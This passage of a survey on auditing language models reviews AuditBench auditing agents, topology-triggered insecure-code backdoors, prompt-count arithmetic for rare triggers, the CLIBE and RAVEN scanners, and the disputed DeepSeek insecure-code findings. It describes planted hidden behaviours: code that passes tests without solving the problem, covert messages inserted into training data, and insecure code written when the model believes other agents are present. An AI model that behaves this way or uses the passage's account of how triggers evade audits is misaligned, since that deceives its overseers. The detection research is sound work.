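In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. The same ways of prompting did not help when the agent had to think of each prompt itself, so trying many varied prompts seems to have mattered more than the tool used.

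Tools that read the model's activations did less well overall. Five of them, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. On these models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with plain chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tested the tools only on models trained from documents would be far too confident in them.

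These rates call for some caution. AuditBench has no clean models, so we don't know how often the agent would confidently describe a hidden behaviour that wasn't there. Allowing ten guesses makes it easier to be right, since an auditor who always lists flattery will be correct about the flattering models without any evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the test isn't blind for those 12.

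An auditor can sometimes find a real oddity in a model without finding the planted one. The games turned up one behaviour that nobody had meant to plant. In about a fifth of the transcripts from the first set of models, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote a reply from an imaginary user. Almost all of these models had received the stricter training. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the behaviour to an error in their training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

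### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool may produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several ways it arose.

Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. At other times the tool distracted it. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the suspect model about a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models produced false confessions.

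The agent could also have the right clue and misunderstand it. For example, one model writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the trigger, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Concept recovery therefore depends on how well a person or agent interprets the evidence, as well as on the search. A stronger agent might interpret some of these clues correctly, but it couldn't make up for a tool that finds nothing, which may be the problem on the hardest models.

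### Behaviours that wait for a context

The 14 behaviours differ in how often they appear. Some show up in ordinary conversation. One model always flatters the user, another promotes itself and a third tries to form an emotional bond. The agent reliably found these by chatting. They have essentially no trigger, so including them in the average overstates how well the agent does on behaviours with hidden conditions.

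Other models have fully semantic triggers and behave normally until a particular context arises. One favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another inserts hidden messages about AI welfare, but only when the context suggests that it is writing training data for another model.

With hints, the agent found two of the context-bound behaviours much more often. In one, the model is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that send many prompts at once.

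The other model, from Kane and colleagues' tests, gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Plain chat rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the activation tools helped. Then the agent made the model write many users' messages at a time, and some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

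Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts in much the same way but then looks for repeated strings. Here the agent recovered a concept by reading the leaked messages for their meaning. This worked even on a version of the model that had learned the behaviour from conversations. The training that planted the behaviour scored that version only on the assistant's replies, so it can't simply have memorised the users' messages from that training.

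A behaviour that appears only in one context can still be easy to find if auditors tend to ask about that context. One model withholds information when a user seems like they might harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, presumably because animal welfare is an obvious subject to test. It found the behaviour in only 37 runs with Petri's summaries, because Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage.

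### Asking for the trigger instead of a verdict

If an auditor suspects a conditional rule, it helps to ask what the condition is. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write insecure code when the prompt suggests that it is one of several AI agents working together, for instance through a statement that another agent has delegated the task. The model writes secure code when it seems to be working alone.

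Wang and Mannby checked carefully that the model had learned this concept and not some simpler cue. They wrapped the same programming tasks in different descriptions of the setting and ran 108 trials of each:

| Setting described in the prompt | Insecure code |
|---|---|
| One agent, with human review | 0% |
| One agent, no human review | 0% |
| One agent, but with multi-agent jargon | 0% |
| Several agents, with human review | 97% |
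| Several agents, no human review | About 100% |

Neither the jargon alone nor the absence of a reviewer had any effect. The trigger worked 98% of the time with five kinds of cue absent from the model's training data, such as chatter between agents in a log file. It worked only 19% of the time on the same test in a version trained on three kinds of cue instead of nine. That version was also trained on fewer examples, so the smaller variety of cues may not fully explain the difference.

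They then gave another language model 36 unlabelled examples of the suspect model's work from different settings and asked it to audit that model. They repeated this with ten random samples, and did the same for the original model without the backdoor.

| Auditor's finding | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a hidden policy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is working among several agents | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

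The yes-or-no verdict was nearly uninformative, because an auditor who has been told to look for a secret will usually report one. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and these rates hold for other models, a verdict of "hidden policy" raises the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 1.1%. Naming the trigger is much more informative, because a wrong guess is unlikely to match the planted condition. Someone who doesn't know the planted trigger can't check for a match, but can test the answer by giving the model new tasks in both settings and comparing the code.

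All ten runs used the same two models, one backdoored and one clean, so they measure how consistently the auditor judges those models, not how often it would be wrong about others. The clean model was also an easy control because it wrote almost no insecure code in any setting, so nothing in its work could have pointed to the presence of other agents as a trigger. A harder control would write insecure code as often as the backdoored model, but at random or for an unrelated reason. Wang and Mannby call the audit a proof of concept and note that a trigger with a weaker effect might be harder to detect.

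The auditor also didn't have to search, because its 36 examples already covered both settings. It only had to notice which examples contained the flaws. If all 36 had come from a model working alone, it would have seen only secure code. The remaining problem is how to get the right context into the sample.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that a share p of ordinary prompts contains the trigger. An auditor who draws n prompts at random misses it every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this must be at most 0.05, so

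n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If one prompt in 100 concerns fruit, a random sample of about 300 prompts, slightly fewer than Hwang and Seok's bound, has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns AI legislation, the same chance requires about 30,000 prompts. If the tool that sends 100 prompts at once drew them at random, it would have a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in 3% of prompts, but less than a 10% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%.

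Including the trigger in one prompt may not be enough, because the payload may appear on only a share a of triggered prompts. The auditor then needs about 3/(p·a) prompts to see it, which is 330 for the fruit model and nearly 1,000 for a trigger as unreliable as the fork. An auditor who wants to see three odd answers before taking them seriously needs about 6.3/p prompts, or 630 for the fruit model.

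An auditor who chooses prompts by topic needs about 3/q of them, where q is the share of prompts within the topic that contain the trigger. If one in ten prompts about technology policy mentions a specific AI law, 30 of them are as likely to include the trigger as 30,000 random ones. The autoencoder's features about AI governance in effect narrowed the AuditBench agent's search in this way.

An auditor with no hint can work through a list of 1,000 topics, trying three prompts on each. This takes 3,000 prompts, however rare the topics are in ordinary use. That is ten times as many as random sampling needs for fruit, but a thousandth of what it needs for a topic that comes up once in a million prompts. The two methods need the same number of prompts for a topic that occurs in about one prompt in 1,000. For anything rarer, the list needs fewer prompts, provided the topic is on it. If it isn't,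 more prompts on the listed topics won't help, whereas random sampling would eventually produce a prompt on it.

A list of topics helps less when the trigger combines topics. If fruit appears in one prompt in 100 and snow sports, independently, in one in 1,000, both appear in one in 100,000, and random sampling needs 300,000 prompts. A list of 1,000 topics has 499,500 pairs. A prompt that mentions 20 topics covers 190 pairs, so in principle about 2,600 such prompts might be enough, but the model may not treat a passing mention as the subject of the prompt. If the trigger is a style, the auditor has to write the same questions in each style on a second list. With 20 styles, the 3,000 prompts become 60,000 if the trigger could be any combination of topic and style.

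All of these figures hold only if the auditor notices the payload when it appears, but a slight preference for Russia's position in one answer about gas pipelines looks like an ordinary opinion. The auditor would do better to ask the same question about two countries, or to give a model the same task twice, telling it first that it works alone and then that it works with others, as Wang and Mannby did. This doubles the number of prompts, and the auditor still has to guess which difference to test.

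## Scans of released models

In most tests so far, somebody knew which models had a backdoor. People who scan a model that a stranger has put online don't know whether it has one, so these scans can't provide detection rates. If a scanner flags such a model, further tests can show that it behaves oddly under some condition, but usually only the developer knows what was in the training data and why. A hidden condition can also exist without anyone having planted it, so each flagged model needs its own argument that it was backdoored.

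### Forty-nine models from Hugging Face

CLIBE looks for backdoors by altering a model's weights. Zeng and colleagues ran it on 49 language models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They chose models with more than 100 downloads a month. CLIBE flags a model whose entropy is below 2.0, and it flagged three of the 49.

Zeng and colleagues then tried the style, structure and fluency triggers on all three. Two of the models, with entropies of about 1.9, misclassified very few texts with these triggers. The third was a BERT model for detecting toxic comments that people had downloaded more than 190,000 times in the previous month. It had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the texts with the fluency trigger, a passage written by a language model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this model has a fluency backdoor. They told Hugging Face, which suggested discussing the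 model on its forum.

A backdoor would likely produce both the low entropy and the high error rate, and the backdoored classifier in the earlier case study on toxic comments had almost the same entropy. But the cause could also be innocent. Adding several harmless sentences after an insult makes the text as a whole less toxic, and a clean classifier might label it harmless for that reason. Adding human-written passages of the same length to the same comments would test this. Even if only machine-written passages changed the label, the developer might have accidentally taught the model that link by padding the "harmless" class with generated text.

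Hidden triggers haven't been ruled out in the other two flagged models either. Zeng and colleagues tested them for three kinds of trigger, but a model that responds to a particular topic could have passed all three tests.

### Uniform answers on sensitive topics

Min and colleagues built a scanner called RAVEN for chatbots that an auditor can only query. It looks for topics on which one model always gives the same answer and other models disagree.

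1. The auditor pairs each of twelve topics with three perspectives. For vaccination, these are pro-vaccine advocacy, anti-vaccine scepticism and uncertainty. Ten prompts for each pair make 360 prompts in total.
2. The auditor sends every prompt to several models, six times each, with settings that let the answers vary.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each answer implies each of the others. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other.
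4. RAVEN computes the semantic entropy of the six answers, −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of answers in cluster c.
5. If the entropy is at most 0.3, RAVEN compares the model's main answer with those of the other models and computes a suspicion score:

S = α · confidence + (1 − α) · divergence

Confidence is 1 when the entropy is 0. Divergence is the share of other models whose main answer has a different meaning. Min and colleagues set α to 0.5.

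The entropy is 0 if all six answers fall in one cluster and 0.45 if five agree and one differs, so the threshold of 0.3 requires all six to agree. If three of four other models then disagree, the formula gives 0.875, or 87.5 on the paper's 100-point scale. The published scores for such cases range from 85 to 92.5, so the strength of the disagreement seems to count as well.

To test RAVEN on known backdoors, Min and colleagues trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to be negative about a public figure, whose name they withhold. They used 100 hostile answers about this person and 100 balanced answers on other subjects. The backdoor was strongest in the Mistral model, which gave negative answers to 88% of new questions about the person. RAVEN compared each trained model with five unmodified ones. It flagged all four trained models, each on at least 71% of the questions, with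 average scores between 86.5 and 91.7.

This shows that RAVEN can detect a strong, consistent slant when the prompts are about the right subject. The researchers already knew whom to ask about, so RAVEN didn't have to find the subject. A stronger test would have included models trained on balanced answers about the same person, to see whether such training makes answers more uniform even without a slant.

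Min and colleagues then scanned five models as their developers released them and reported anomalies on nine of the twelve topics. The table covers the twelve cases that scored at least 85. None of these cases came from the fifth model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Topics (number of cases) | One of the flagged answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Climate change (3), feminism (1) | A cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings | 90–100 |
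| Mistral-7B | Tesla (2), vaccination (1), surveillance (1) | There are no valid philosophical arguments for vaccine uncertainty | 90–100 |
| Llama-2-7B | Surveillance (1), immigration (1), atheism (1) | Security does not justify surveillance | 85–100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The public figure (1) | The person's public behaviour has hurt their reputation | 85 |

### Bias, policy or backdoor

Min and colleagues conclude that these models contain semantic backdoors. That is a much stronger claim than that they gave uniform and unusual answers.

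If a topic switches on a hidden rule, the rule should affect the answers to most questions about that topic, as it did in the four trained models. But only three of GPT-4o's answers to RAVEN's 30 questions about climate change are among the high-scoring cases. For Mistral's answers about Tesla, it was two out of 30. Min and colleagues say the slants persisted across related prompts. Other cases may also have scored below 85. Still, the listed cases look more like firm opinions on particular questions than a rule about a topic.

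The suspicion score doesn't help tell these apart, because several answers from untouched models scored higher than the average for models with a planted backdoor. A model can also disagree with its peers because it is right. GPT-4o was probably the most capable of the five models, and the other four were small, so a firm answer from GPT-4o might just reflect better knowledge.

Biased training data could produce the same results. Min and colleagues argue that a bias from common training data should appear in every model, so a slant in only one model points to a backdoor. But developers also use their own finetuning data, and a lopsided set of examples about Tesla would affect only that developer's model. A developer might also choose a slant on purpose, such as by openly training its chatbot to reject arguments against vaccination. RAVEN would flag that chatbot if competitors' chatbots were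 more equivocal.

Min and colleagues defend counting unintended cases by arguing that these are hard to tell from planted ones, so an audit should look for both. They add that hidden biases raise questions of fairness even if nobody planted them. Someone choosing a chatbot to summarise the news should care about a slant whatever its origin, so this is a good reason to run the scan, but it doesn't justify treating a flag as evidence of tampering.

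Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more modest claim from a similar comparison. They convert each model's answer to a question into an embedding that represents its meaning. For model j, they compute

D_j = average over questions and other models k of cos-dist( e_j, e_k )

where e_j and e_k are the embeddings of the two models' answers to the same question. A high D_j means that a model's answers are unusual compared with this particular group of models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that it doesn't show whether anyone intended the difference, and that other comparison models could give other results.

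On 100 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 deviated strongly when run on DeepSeek's own service, but not when hosted by Amazon. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about US politics. Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers about Meta, while the open Llama 4 model behind it did not. At least part of such behaviour seems to depend on how a company runs its model, so an auditor who scans only the downloadable weights could miss it.

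Varying the questions can also narrow down the reason for a refusal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. That these claims are true suggests that the subject caused the refusals, even though a low compliance rate on this benchmark looks like good safety training. The results don't show at what stage the refusals entered the system, or who decided on them.

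### Insecure code for sensitive customers

The best-known claim about conditional behaviour in a released model is about the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports tests on the full 671-billion-parameter model. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't have affected the results.

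CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and tried each with 121 versions of a phrase in the system prompt that described the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model answered every combination five times, and another language model rated the security of the code. The customer didn't change what the code had to do, so it shouldn't have affected the rating.

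CrowdStrike reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Without such a mention, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of the Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer before it refused, so the refusal must come from the weights.

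The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Fifty tasks with five answers each make 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 other phrases to compare, a few gaps this large should appear even if no phrase has any effect. The pattern across several related phrases is more persuasive, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rate for each phrase.

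The rating method is another possible weakness. A CrowdStrike analyst checked 85 of the programs and found that the language model used as a rater was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If the rater's errors depended on whether a program mentioned Tibet, they could produce part of the difference. Removing names of places and groups before rating the code would rule this out.

On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz describes four failed attempts to reproduce the result, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Each of the three attempts that measured security compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control:

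- The first used 20 tasks with five answers each and a language model as the judge, as CrowdStrike had done.
- The second asked the judge a simpler yes-or-no question about a specific flaw.
- The third used 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark and a program that checks code for known flaws, with no language model as judge.

None showed a noticeable difference. The remaining attempt tested whether the model became worse at programming in general, but the model solved the problems normally. It began refusing only when the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

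These failures leave the effect CrowdStrike reported unconfirmed, but they don't refute it. In the first attempt, the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The benchmark test is more informative because it didn't rely on a judge. But if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of 282 programs with 282 others would reach ordinary statistical significance only about two times in three. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details of its method, and the people who tried to reproduce it had no security background.

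OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton later found that four newer Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the US government. The trigger and the models are different, so this doesn't confirm the finding about Tibet.

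Even if CrowdStrike's effect is real, it is much weaker than the backdoors researchers plant. Wang and Mannby's model wrote insecure code almost always when its trigger was present and never when it was absent. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 19% to 27%, which hardly meets the "far more often" in Min and colleagues' definition. Someone might choose a weak effect to avoid detection, but a side effect of other training could easily be weak too.

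CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose unintentionally taught the model to associate certain groups with bad qualities. This association might then have led it to write less secure code for those groups.

Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it would otherwise have had. Many countries besides China oppose the Islamic State, so "groups that the model classifies as bad" may describe the trigger better than "subjects sensitive in China". An auditor could compare the two descriptions by asking for code on behalf of an invented extremist group with no connection to China. If that code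 were also worse, "subjects sensitive in China" would be too narrow.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean classifier can contain natural triggers, such as Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, measured how common these triggers are. They downloaded 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers from trusted sources and searched each for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant. They counted an image trigger only if it was no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind, and found 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in every model.

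The table shows average success rates for 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the best target class that Tao and colleagues found for each classifier.

| Kind of trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image from another picture | 99.95% |
| Change of style | 90% |
| Patch | 88% |
| Filter | 68% |
| Warp | 32% |

Some of the 315 triggers would be odd to call backdoors. If half of an image comes from a picture of an aeroplane, "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer. That reasoning applies less well to the patches. One patch covered 0.9% of the image and made a clean classifier assign 94% of 50,000 photos to the same class. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small triggers, so by its criterion the clean model would look more suspicious than the one with the planted patch.

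Text classifiers have natural triggers too. A clean film-review classifier misclassified 90% of the test reviews after Tao and colleagues added the word "tomatoes" to them. One guess is that the word picked up a negative association from the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

Most of these triggers seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three classifiers on different random samples of the same dataset and searched each for a trigger patch. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked at least 80% of the time on the other two models. This supports comparing a suspect model with clean models trained on the same data, as Berta and colleagues did.

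A natural trigger is a correct result if a scanner is meant to detect whether an attacker could manipulate the model, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect tampering. Tao and colleagues ran three scanners on the clean models. Neural Cleanse found 24 working triggers, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* had already reported that natural triggers cause many false alarms in scans for tampering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* hypothesizes that a scanner's false alarm rate rises with the number of natural vulnerabilities in the models it scans.

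In language models, the problem is worse for concepts than for strings. Li and colleagues point out that a search must exclude words that naturally go with the target response, but nearly every topic naturally changes what a model writes. Excluding all such topics would also exclude the planted topics.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one released model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. The share of flags that are right is

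95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

If one released model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 2% of the scanner's flags would be right, even though it is better than most of the scanners tested on semantic triggers. If one in 100 had a backdoor, 16% would be right. Nobody knows the real rate, so both rates are only illustrations.

If a second scanner with the same accuracy and independent errors also flags the model, the chance of a backdoor rises from 1.9% to 27%. A flag from a third such scanner raises it to 87%. But two scanners that search for small patches could both find the same natural trigger in a clean model, in which case the second flag would add little evidence. A better second test would check something different, such as whether the model gives wrong answers to ordinary inputs that fit the suspected concept.

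Lowering the false alarm rate would also help, but a low enough rate would be hard to demonstrate. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would need to scan roughly 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and the CLIBE benchmark had only 960.

Those clean models would also have to resemble the ones that people download. Khilar's method, which looks for a trigger in the weight changes from finetuning, raised no false alarms on clean models trained with the study's usual settings. But it flagged two of the clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but Khilar could make that correction only after noticing the problem. Someone scanning a stranger's model may not know the learning rate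 or anything else about how it was trained.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, 49 clean models would produce two or three flags on average, and CLIBE raised three, so the flag alone is little reason to suspect the toxic-comment classifier. The evidence against it is how far its entropy fell below the threshold and its errors on comments containing machine-written text.
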